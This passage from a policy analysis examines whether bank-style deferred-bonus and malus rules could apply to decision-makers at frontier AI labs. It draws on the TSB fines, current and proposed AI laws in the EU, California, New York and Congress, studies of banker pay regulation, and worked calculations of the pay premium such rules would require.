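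The fines on TSB came four years and eight months after the move, and the fine on Abarca came nearly five years after it. If TSB had awarded a bonus in March 2018 on today's minimum terms, with four equal yearly instalments, it would have paid the last one in March 2022, nine months before its fines. TSB froze the awards early, so it could still cancel them. A lab that waited for a regulator's verdict before freezing awards would often have little left to cancel.

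### How far the case resembles a model release

Much of this could happen at an AI lab. The lab might announce a launch date before it finishes testing, drop a test because the team sees no risk, and give the chief executive a very long report with a short assurance attached. The draft's decision log would record the assurance and the approvals. It would probably miss the equivalent of the one-centre test, which nobody at TSB wrote down.

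The PRA's method would also work for AI labs. Its case depended on what Abarca had asked SABIS for and when, which the PRA could establish from letters and board papers written before the failure. The PRA did not have to decide whether a sensible board would have gone ahead. A supervisor could examine a model release in the same way, even if experts disagreed about how dangerous the model was.

The resemblance weakens after the release. TSB's customers noticed the failure almost immediately, and engineers could trace many of the faults. If a model helped someone plan an attack two years later, investigators might never establish how much it had contributed. TSB also bore much of the cost itself, and that cost was nearly seven times the fines. A lab might pay almost nothing for harm to outsiders. Some AI releases are less dangerous than TSB's move in one respect, because a lab that provides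 a model through its own servers can withdraw it, as long as it hasn't published the weights.

The PRA also had rules to apply. Its guidance on accountability already gave poor monitoring of an outside supplier as an example of a failure for which a senior manager could be held accountable. No comparable rule specifies how thoroughly a lab must test an AI agent before giving it internet access. Without one, a supervisor would have to judge whether a manager took "reasonable steps" against the lab's own safety framework, which the lab can rewrite.

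### What AI regulators can do now

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that rules on the most capable models have begun to converge on requiring companies to adopt and publish safety frameworks. The EU, California and New York each have a law with roughly this requirement, but none of the three regulates staff pay.

| | What it can require | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, under the AI Act | Documents, access to a model for testing, safety measures, withdrawal of a model from the EU market | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
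| California, under SB 53 | A published safety framework that the company must follow, and reports of serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York, under the RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

The AI Office has the strongest powers. It could ask a signatory of the code of practice who approves training runs and how the company's incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, since the code lists such incentives as a sign of a healthy culture. A company that refused to answer could face a fine. But no rule lets the AI Office order a company to defer a bonus, and it can fine companies but not their managers.

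SB 53 contains something close to a role test, although for a different purpose. Its strongest whistleblower protections apply to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. At the example lab, the six safety advisers would clearly qualify. A research lead might not, because the definition covers people who deal with risk rather than those whose work creates it. Still, California law already treats some lab employees differently because of what they do.

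New York's law sets up an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Of the three, New York has the institution with the most obvious experience of the bank approach, but that institution has no mandate to apply the approach to pay.

The state fines are tiny relative to these companies' revenue. A lab with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million every ten and a half minutes. The EU could fine the same lab up to $1.5 billion. Where fines are as small as the states', a rule that puts a manager's own deferred pay at stake could have more effect than the fine.

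### Bills before Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill would require large developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

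The bill grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, that draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws on the development of AI models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed but judged that the override would make it do more harm than good.

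Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and members of Congress have put forward two other major proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None of the three had become law by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in these ways:

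- The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

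All of these provisions concern models and companies, and none deals with pay. If a pay rule were added to each, an auditor under the FRONTIER Act could check the list of risk takers against the lab's records of who approved what, and the regulator under the MONITOR Act could ask for the list with each application. The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would be best placed to identify risk takers, because they would work on site and be more likely to learn if a committee always does what one senior researcher says.

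### An industry body or a federal agency

The heads of the leading labs disagree about who should regulate AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a standards body modeled on FINRA, which the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. It would start with voluntary reviews before release, which could later become a condition of selling a model. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block releases from the day it opens. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which compares the two proposals, adds that Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers an international forum led by the United States.

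An industry body could probably hire faster and pay better than a government agency, and its staff would know how labs work. But it would have a severe conflict of interest in regulating pay, because its funders would include the chief executives at the top of every list of material risk-takers, and it would decide when those executives should lose their bonuses. Government oversight reduces this problem if the overseer can impose a rule that the industry doesn't want.

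Amodei's agency would be more independent, and its power to block releases would give a lab good reason to answer questions about its list. But the agency would also depend more on politics. Six federal agencies have failed to finish the Dodd-Frank rule on bankers' pay in the sixteen years since Congress required it.

FINRA registers individual brokers and can bar them from the industry, and the FAA certifies individual pilots and mechanics. Neither proposal, as Axios describes it, includes this kind of oversight of individuals. A regulator built on either model could keep a register of the people who approve training runs and releases. The register would do for labs what the Senior Managers Regime does for banks, and a pay rule could also use it.

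Axios also reports a worry that rules written for the largest companies will protect them from smaller rivals, which can't afford the lawyers. The draft's spending threshold of $1 billion a year would exempt most start-ups from a pay rule, so this objection is weaker here than against mandatory testing.

### Staff who understand the decisions

A supervisor can enforce a rule only if its staff can keep up with the work the rule covers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that a proposal for mandatory pre-release checks by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would be binding only to the extent that CAISI had the people and tools to keep up with every new frontier model. It adds that, because there are roughly five frontier labs, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.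 In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, argues instead for a competitive market of independent verifiers, because the technology moves faster than any law.

Checking a pay list should need fewer people than testing models. Five labs like the example lab would list 250 people in total. The PRA's supervisors reviewed requests to exclude 450 people at 12 firms for a single year. They managed this partly because they already knew how banks work. A supervisor of AI labs would have to learn what a research lead does before it could tell whether a lab had left one off its list.

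In the TSB case, any careful reader could see that the subcontractors' confirmations had caveats and that nobody had asked for an update. But it took technical knowledge to recognise that testing one data centre instead of two was dangerous, and TSB's own IT department missed it. This suggests that a pay supervisor for AI labs could do a useful share of the work with ordinary investigators, but would need engineers, perhaps borrowed from a testing body such as CAISI, to judge whether a skipped evaluation was a serious lapse.

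### Reaching employees in California

Most of the people on a lab's list would probably work in California, whichever government wrote the rule. The UK pay rules apply to the British branches of foreign banks, but only for activities carried on from the UK. A copy of that rule would cover an American lab's London office but not the committee that approves its releases. A British firm is also expected to include staff elsewhere in its group, but only those who pose a risk to the British firm.

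The EU AI Act has a wider reach because it applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The EU could in principle make a pay rule a condition of access to that market. A company in California would then have to write pay deferral into contracts governed by Californian law.

California law makes it much easier to withhold deferred pay (malus) than to recover pay an employee has already received (clawback). The Labor Code generally forbids employers to take back wages they have paid, but in *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009) the California Supreme Court upheld a bonus plan under which an employee who resigned lost shares that had not yet vested. A lab could probably hold back pay on clear written conditions, so a rule for labs should rely on long deferral and early freezes.

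A company could also move posts, formally or in practice. It might make a European subsidiary formally responsible for its models, as OpenAI has done by giving oversight under the code to the board of OpenAI Ireland, and then list the subsidiary's directors. A regulator could respond as the PRA did in the TSB case, where it treated a sister company that TSB relied on like any other supplier. A director in Dublin who approved a model on the strength of a short letter from headquarters in San Francisco would be in much the same position as Abarca.

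That answer helps a regulator reach the subsidiary's directors, but the people in San Francisco would still be off the list. The draft test covers them because it depends on who has authority over the model, regardless of which company employs them. To find out who they are, a regulator would still need the lab's cooperation or the power to demand records. If a lab moved its real decision-makers to a country with no such rule, the regulator could only restrict the lab's access to its market.

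### Statute, licence or pledge

If a release goes badly wrong and the lab's board decides not to cut anyone's pay, what happens next depends on where the duty to consider cuts comes from.

If the duty is in a statute, the regulator can investigate and fine the lab, and an employee cannot rely on a contract that broke the rule. A statute would also bind every large lab in the country. But a statute takes years to write and is hard to amend, which matters for a test whose limit on training runs may need to change every year. Congress could put the duty to keep a list and defer pay in the statute and let a regulator set the limits.

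A licence condition would be easier to adjust. If a lab needed approval for each advanced model, as under the MONITOR Act, the regulator could refuse to consider the next application until the board had explained its decision. A few weeks' delay could cost a lab far more than a Californian fine. But the threat may be too large to use, because a regulator would come under heavy pressure if it held up a useful and apparently safe model over one manager's bonus, and the lab would know this. A licence condition would work better alongside smaller penalties, such as fines on the manager or the lab.

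A board that broke a voluntary pledge would face only criticism. A lab could adopt a pledge next month without waiting for Congress, but it could also abandon it. Anthropic has already narrowed its original commitment to pause.

A lab could use California's SB 53 to make its pledge about pay harder to break. The law requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not. If a lab included the list, the deferral period and the duty to consider cuts in that framework, they would arguably become enforceable. The lab could still change the framework, but it would have to publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days. At Anthropic, the pledge would probably be enforceable if it were in the Frontier Compliance Framework, but not if it were in the voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

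## Effects on risk-taking and hiring

In laboratory experiments, people take less risk when they can lose a bonus later. It is less clear that pay rules have made whole banks safer, and banks have raised other kinds of pay to offset the rules. AI labs also compete hard for staff, so they would probably respond to a pay rule in similar ways.

### A laboratory experiment

Harris, Mercieca and colleagues (2019), in *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?*, describe an experiment in which participants chose investments and could earn a small cash bonus. Each participant first invested an imaginary inheritance, which showed how much risk they would take with their own money. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three bonus schemes and asked them to invest for an imaginary bank:

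- Proportional: the bonus rose with the profit, and a loss cost the participant nothing.
- Capped: the bonus rose with the profit up to a limit.
- Malus: the bonus rose with the profit, but the participant lost it if the investment failed in the following period.

Participants on the proportional scheme took more risk for the bank than they had with their own money. Those on the capped and malus schemes chose high-risk investments less often. But when the researchers paid a bonus only for hitting a high profit target, all three groups took more risk, and the differences between them were no longer statistically significant.

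In a follow-up with 253 people, Harris, Tanaka and Soane made the bonus depend on beating other participants, and this also weakened the effect of the cap and malus. If an AI lab deferred a research lead's bonus but paid it only when the lab's model beat a competitor's, the deferral might do little to reduce risk-taking. Participants took less risk when their bonus depended on their team avoiding a loss, and a lab could set a similar condition.

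The cap may also have discouraged effort. Participants could reveal more investment options by doing sums. The team's poster, *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choices*, reports that 19.3 per cent of the capped group did not attempt a single sum, compared with 8.8 per cent of the proportional group and 6.8 per cent of the malus group. The evidence is weak, because the capped and proportional groups had only 57 people each, and the percentages represent 11 people and five. There was no sign that malus reduced effort.

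The experiment probably overstates the effect malus would have at a lab. Participants lost the bonus automatically if the investment failed, but a real board has to decide whether to cut someone's pay, and bank boards have often decided not to.

### Bank risk after the rules

The UK's first pay code, from 2010, made banks defer part of their executives' bonuses. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, compared UK banks with other UK companies before and after the code. Systemic risk, the danger that trouble at one firm spreads through the financial system, rose in both groups after 2010 but less at the banks. More of the banks' chief executives also left without being forced out. An earlier version, summarised in Chicago Booth Review's *Does Limiting Bankers’ Pay Work?* (2016), used data on 2,470 executives at 532 UK companies from 2006 to 2012.

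The results depend heavily on the comparison group, because governments were tightening many other bank rules at the same time, and those rules did not apply to supermarkets or oil companies. *Deregulating Banker Pay* (De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) finds that the fall in UK banks' contribution to systemic risk does not hold up when they are compared with EU or American banks. The departures are also hard to interpret, since running a bank had become less pleasant for reasons other than pay.

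The evidence on the EU's bonus cap, which has limited variable pay relative to fixed pay since 2014, is less favourable. *Compensation Regulation in Banking* (Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner, 2023) found that banks raised fixed pay to compensate executives and that risk did not fall, although they call this evidence only suggestive. More executives left on average, but chief executives of poorly performing banks accounted for the increase.

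The results changed between versions of the study. *Effectiveness and (In)Efficiencies of Compensation Regulation*, a 2018 working-paper version, reported many signs that risk had risen. Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner's 2019 draft found no evidence that the cap had caused a substantial outflow of executives from EU banking. The study compared EU banks with American banks while EU banks were still recovering from the eurozone debt crisis. De Angelis and colleagues add that the cap did not constrain most EU banks outside the UK.

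A study of the UK's removal of its bonus cap in 2023 compared UK banks with EU banks that still had the cap. It found little evidence of an immediate rise in the risk of extreme losses, though the cost of insuring UK banks' debt may have begun to rise slowly in early 2025. UK banks did borrow more, and their shares became more sensitive to the overall market, by 15 to 22 per cent of the average level. Extreme losses are rare, so their absence over two years is weak evidence that the cap was unnecessary.

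None of these studies isolates the effect of deferral, the part of the bank rules that the draft test for labs would borrow. The UK code combined deferral with other requirements, and the other two studies concern the bonus cap. Even for the cap, *Does the bonus cap work?* (2023), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, noted that no empirical paper had clearly identified the cap's effect on individual risk takers.

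### Higher fixed pay

Banks can respond to limits on bonuses by raising fixed pay. Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022), in *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules*, followed the pay of material risk takers at six large UK banks from 2014 to 2019. About 4 per cent of them had bonuses close to the limit of twice their fixed pay. The next year, their fixed pay grew about 5 per cent more than that of similar colleagues, and their total pay did not grow significantly more slowly.

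Most of the increase came through role-based allowances, which a bank pays people for holding a post and can adjust when they move. The cap therefore moved money out of bonuses and into pay that the bank could not defer or cancel, as it could with bonuses.

Sakalauskaite and Harris also studied a 2016 UK change that raised the minimum deferral period from three years to five or seven for some senior risk takers and left it unchanged for the rest. They compared 298 people whose period rose with 480 whose period did not. Between 2015 and 2016, total pay rose by 8.9 per cent in the first group and 6.8 per cent in the second. On the first group's average pay of £963,000, the difference is about £20,000 a year.

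Some of that pay increase may have had nothing to do with deferral. The affected staff were more senior, and some may have been promoted. The Senior Managers Regime also began in 2016, and people with new legal responsibilities might have asked for more money. Pay also rose faster for affected staff outside that regime, so the regime probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But some of the results lost statistical significance when the researchers left out one bank at a time.

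The researchers thought the cost of waiting was too small to explain the rise in pay. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, they estimated that spreading a whole bonus over three years cost the employee about 7.5 per cent of its value, and that extending this to seven years cost another 3.5 per cent. The second figure looks too low, because with equal yearly instalments the extra cost is 3.5 per cent when the period is extended to five years but 6.8 per cent when it is extended to seven. Waiting may therefore explain more of the rise for the most senior staff than they concluded.

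Banks also reduced voluntary deferral. On average, affected staff had 4.7 per cent of their bonuses deferred beyond the legal minimum before the change, and 2.2 per cent a year later. A lab whose shares already vest slowly could react to a pay rule in the same way, by releasing everything above the minimum sooner.

### When compulsory deferral backfires

Deferring a bonus can make an employee more careful because a disaster has more time to happen before the bonus is paid. Suppose careful work keeps the chance of a disaster at 1 per cent a year and careless work raises it to 5 per cent. The employee will receive £1 million if no disaster happens before the payment date. If the bonus is paid after one year, careful work raises the chance of receiving it from 95 to 99 per cent, which is worth £40,000. If it is paid after four years, careful work raises the chance from about 81.5 to 96.1 per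 cent, which is worth about £146,000. If the employee would need £100,000 to make up for the extra effort, only the four-year bonus makes careful work worthwhile.

The calculation treats the bonus as fixed, but the employer writes the contract and can change the rest of it. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) starts from this point. In its model, a bank's shareholders want less care than the public does because taxpayers bear part of the loss if the bank fails. A law that delays bonuses changes what each level of care costs the shareholders, but not what they want.

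Deferring a bonus makes it more expensive for the employer because employees usually value future money less than their employer does. In the model, a bonus worth *B* to the employee today costs the employer *B* × e^(*dT*), where *T* is the number of years until payment and *d* is the employee's yearly discount rate minus the employer's. If the gap is 10 percentage points, a bonus worth £500,000 to the employee costs about £746,000 after four years and £1.36 million after ten. The extra cost acts like a tax on the contract, and employees take more care if the tax falls more heavily on contracts that encourage careless work.

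Rival job offers largely determine whether a minimum deferral period for bonuses leads to more careful work. If an employee could earn a lot elsewhere, the pay package has to match that offer, so competition sets its total value. The employer can then get more care only by paying later, so contracts that encourage careful work already have long delays. A moderate minimum period adds nothing to the cost of those contracts but makes contracts with quick bonuses more expensive, so shareholders choose to encourage more care.

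The effect of deferral is harder to predict for an employee without a good rival offer, because the employer can also get more care by offering a larger bonus. Deferral might then make careful work the more expensive choice for the employer. The result depends on how quickly evidence of bad decisions appears, and a regulator would struggle to measure that speed.

Very long deferral reduces care in every version of the model because more care requires a larger bonus, and a larger bonus costs the employer more to delay. Past some point, the employer saves money by paying a smaller bonus and accepting less care, and it adds salary if it still has to match a rival's offer. Clawback does not prevent this unless it also covers salary.

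AI researchers with several offers fit the case in which moderate deferral increases care. But the model assumes a disaster that everyone can see and a bonus that depends on avoiding it. If a lab released an AI model that contributed to an attack and nobody traced the connection, a longer deferral period would give the researcher no extra reason to be careful. Hoffmann and colleagues also warn that a single rule for executives, traders and risk managers will backfire for some of them. Using the same deferral period for a lab's chief executive, research leads and safety advisers could cause the same problem.

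One proposal is to rely mainly on making shareholders bear more of the losses, which for banks means requiring more capital, and to use deferred pay as a supplement. The closest equivalent for a lab would be liability for harm to outsiders, which the draft SAFE AI Act would impose for some unintended actions by models.

### Why the UK loosened its rules

The UK had gone further on deferral than the EU or international norms, and critics said this made its banks less competitive. According to Stephenson Harwood's *Further relaxation of UK bankers' remuneration rules* (2024), they complained that the rules made it unappealing to work for a large UK bank at home or overseas. The overseas effect matters for AI, because if a pay rule follows the employer abroad, a UK bank's trader in New York may wait years for money that a trader at an American bank there receives at once.

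Since 2023 the regulators have also had a secondary legal objective to support the UK's international competitiveness and growth. They could also defend looser terms on safety grounds. According to ISS's *October 2025 UK Bankers' Remuneration Rules Update* (2025), they reasoned that bonuses are easier to cut than salaries, so a rule that makes bonuses more attractive to staff could leave banks with more pay to adjust when something goes wrong. The studies of fixed pay give this argument some support.

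Evidence since the UK removed the cap gives less support to the competitiveness argument. De Angelis and colleagues found no significant rise in UK banks' share values relative to EU banks. Total pay per person in top management rose by about 18.7 per cent relative to EU banks, with variable pay up 32.1 per cent and fixed pay down 15.4 per cent. The researchers attribute the rise to banks using their new freedom to bid against each other for the same people. Executives may also have used the change to raise their own pay, but pay rose for lower managers too, which favours the bidding explanation.

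### Competition for AI researchers

AI labs have been bidding against each other on a larger scale. In June 2025 Sam Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered OpenAI staff $100 million signing bonuses. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few senior people had received such offers. A month later Meta named Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, as chief scientist of its new superintelligence lab.

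Researchers also move to start-ups and back. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz left OpenAI, helped found Thinking Machines Lab, and returned to OpenAI in January 2026. California, where many researchers work, generally does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Unvested shares are therefore one of the few ways a lab can discourage staff from leaving.

Some of those ties have loosened. In December 2025, OpenAI dropped its requirement that new staff stay six months before any shares vest. If a recruit receives $8 million in shares that vest quarterly over four years and leaves after three months, they now keep a sixteenth of the award, or $500,000. Under the old terms, they would have kept nothing. The change makes it safer to accept a job, because a recruit who is dismissed early can still keep some shares. It also suggests that a lab acting alone would be reluctant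 to adopt a four-year wait with conditions attached.

### What deferral adds to vesting

The delay would not be new for many employees at AI labs. If the same $8 million award vests in equal parts at the end of each of four years, and a supervisor counts all of it as variable pay from the day of the award, the lab is already deferring the whole amount. That is more than the UK's minimum terms require, so the rule would change only the conditions on the shares. The lab would have to be able to cancel unvested shares after a serious failure, not only when someone leaves, and to reclaim vested shares.

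This change would cost little and put a lot of money at stake. A year after joining, the employee would still have $6 million that the lab could cancel. That amount would fall to $2 million after three years, and the employee would have almost nothing at stake in a decision made in the last month of the fourth year unless the lab had made further awards.

A supervisor could instead treat the $2 million that vests each year as pay for that year's work. The lab would then have to hold back part of it for four years past the normal vesting date. This would protect the public better against problems that surface slowly, but it would cost the employee much more. A regulator would have to choose between the two readings before anyone could estimate what a pay rule for labs would cost.

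### The premium on a $2 million award

Suppose a researcher has offers from two labs, each with $2 million a year in variable pay. The uncovered lab pays everything at once. The covered lab pays 60 per cent at once and defers 40 per cent, or $800,000, in four equal yearly instalments. Each year there is some chance that the covered lab cancels whatever it has not yet paid. How much more must it offer for the researcher to value the two offers equally?

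If the researcher's yearly discount rate is *r* and the yearly chance of cancellation is *p*, an instalment due in *k* years is worth ((1 − *p*) / (1 + *r*))^*k* of its face value today. At a discount rate of 4 per cent and a 2 per cent chance of cancellation, the four instalments are worth on average 86.4 cents per dollar. The whole award is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.864, or about 94.6 cents per dollar, so the covered lab has to offer $2 million ÷ 0.9456, or about $2.115 million.

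The table gives the yearly premium at two discount rates. Sakalauskaite and Harris used the lower rate. The higher rate might suit someone who wants to buy a house now or invest in a friend's start-up.

| Chance each year that the lab cancels the unpaid part | Premium at a 4 per cent discount rate | Premium at a 15 per cent discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | $77,000 (3.8 per cent) | $259,000 (12.9 per cent) |
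| 2 per cent | $115,000 (5.8 per cent) | $292,000 (14.6 per cent) |
| 10 per cent | $267,000 (13.3 per cent) | $424,000 (21.2 per cent) |

The UK's actual terms are stricter for an award this size, because banks must defer 60 per cent of anything above £660,000. At $1.30 to the pound, the premiums in the middle row would rise to about $152,000 and $405,000. Interest on the deferred part would lower the premiums. If that part were cash earning 4 per cent a year, the researcher with the lower discount rate would need only about $40,000 to accept a 2 per cent chance of cancellation.

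The calculation leaves out the researcher's dislike of uncertainty, which would raise the premium. It also assumes that the awards are paid in cash or in shares that can be sold at once. An uncovered start-up's shares may be hard to sell for years, which would narrow the gap between the offers or reverse it.

The researcher's yearly income would return to $2 million by the fifth payday. The covered lab pays $1.2 million of the original award on the first payday, and by the fifth it pays $1.2 million plus four instalments of $200,000 from earlier awards. The lasting difference is the $2 million balance that the lab holds back from the fourth award onwards, which the researcher cannot spend and could lose.

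Paying researchers a premium for the chance of cancellation does not remove their incentive to be careful. The lab pays the premium either way, and a researcher still loses the unpaid money after a careless decision. Someone who expects to be careful also needs a smaller premium. At the lower discount rate, a researcher who puts the chance of cancellation at 2 per cent would accept about $152,000 a year less than one who puts it at 10 per cent. The covered lab might therefore attract more careful people, provided that its board punishes carelessness and not bad luck.

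### Buy-outs and leavers

A competitor can undo deferral by paying a recruit what they would lose by leaving. For the researcher in the example, this would cost up to $2 million, much less than the offers Altman described. A researcher who knows about a mistake that nobody else has noticed has the most to gain from such a deal, because it replaces pay they could lose if the mistake were discovered with money they can keep. De Angelis and colleagues cite a similar argument that competition between banks lets people leave before the risks they took come to light.

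UK regulators tried to close this gap. Under rules the PRA introduced in 2017, a bank that bought out a recruit's lost bonus had to be able to reduce the replacement award if the former employer found misconduct or a failure of risk management. A similar rule could apply to AI labs, but it would have no effect when someone moved to an employer it did not cover. It would also require the former lab to investigate someone who had already left, and perhaps to share confidential findings with a competitor.

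Letting leavers keep their deferred pay would be simpler. The lab would keep paying the instalments on the original dates and could still cancel them after a serious failure. A competitor would have no forfeited pay to buy out. The lab would lose the retention benefit that supporters of deferral sometimes promise, because researchers could leave without forfeiting any of their deferred pay.

A further reason to give up that benefit at an AI lab is that some people leave because they think the company is being reckless, and a rule that cost them $2 million for resigning would encourage them to stay and keep quiet. In 2024, after Vox reported on its exit agreements, OpenAI dropped terms that threatened to take vested shares from departing staff who refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. To avoid giving labs a similar threat, a pay rule should bar them from cancelling deferred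 pay because someone resigned or criticised the company.

### Refusing the post

A researcher could avoid the rule without changing employer by turning down a seat on the release committee. A seat with no extra pay would cost them the equivalent of $115,000 a year under the table's 4 per cent rate and 2 per cent chance of cancellation. Many would prefer to stay off the committee and influence its decisions through informal advice.

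The lab could pay an allowance for a committee seat, as banks do for some posts. The allowance would be fixed pay, but this is less of a problem than under the bonus cap because it would add to the deferred award, not replace it. A lab that refused to pay an allowance might fill its committee with people who have little variable pay to defer, which is one of the evasions the draft test has to guard against.

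Some refusals of deferred pay would be welcome. A research lead who did not want it might give up the power to launch large runs alone, and the training committee would then also review each one.

### Start-ups and other countries

The draft test covers only labs that spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development. A smaller company could attract researchers by offering to pay everything at once, and some of them could do work there that would put them on the list at a large lab. At the chip prices assumed earlier, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, so a start-up spending $200 million a year could afford several. Lowering the spending threshold would bring such companies under the test, but it would also burden companies much less able to pay the premium.

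Hoffmann and colleagues distinguish traders, who can often move to hedge funds outside the bank rules, from executives of traditional banks, who mostly look for jobs at other banks. Research leads at a lab resemble the traders because they can start companies that investors will back. The chief executive of a large lab has few comparable posts to move to, and a founder would have to leave the company they built. A rule would therefore be least likely to drive away the people with the final say over releases.

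Researchers could avoid a rule that covered only domestic jobs by moving abroad. A rule that applied to any lab selling models in a large market would still cover a researcher who moved from San Francisco to Singapore with the same employer, but not one who joined a foreign lab that did not sell in that market. The evidence from banking gives little reason to expect many researchers to leave, although it concerns executives and comes mostly from the bonus cap.

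### One rule for all the large labs

The covered lab in the example needs a premium because its competitor does not defer pay. If every large lab had to defer pay on the same terms, none would need to pay more to match the others. The Financial Stability Forum made the same argument for banks in 2009. Hoffmann and colleagues show that when an employee's best alternative is another covered bank, the rule lowers the value of that alternative too. The premium would then depend on what start-ups, investment funds and universities could offer.

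Bankers' pay rose after the UK removed its cap on their bonuses in 2023, which suggests that a common limit can restrain a bidding war. This is an imperfect guide to deferral, because a deferral rule, unlike the cap, does not limit how large a bonus a competitor can offer. Labs could still outbid each other with larger deferred awards or, as banks did under the cap, with more fixed pay.

Even without a common rule, the cost would be small if the list were short. If all 50 people on the example lab's list had the researcher's $2 million award, matching an uncovered competitor would cost $5.8 million to $14.6 million a year at a 2 per cent chance of cancellation. The true figure would be higher because the directors would have larger awards, but it would still be a small fraction of the $10 billion a year that an earlier example assumed a lab spends on research computing. Losing one exceptional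 researcher could cost the lab more than these premiums, and no premium calculated from discount rates would keep someone who did not want their pay to depend on a board's judgement of their mistakes.
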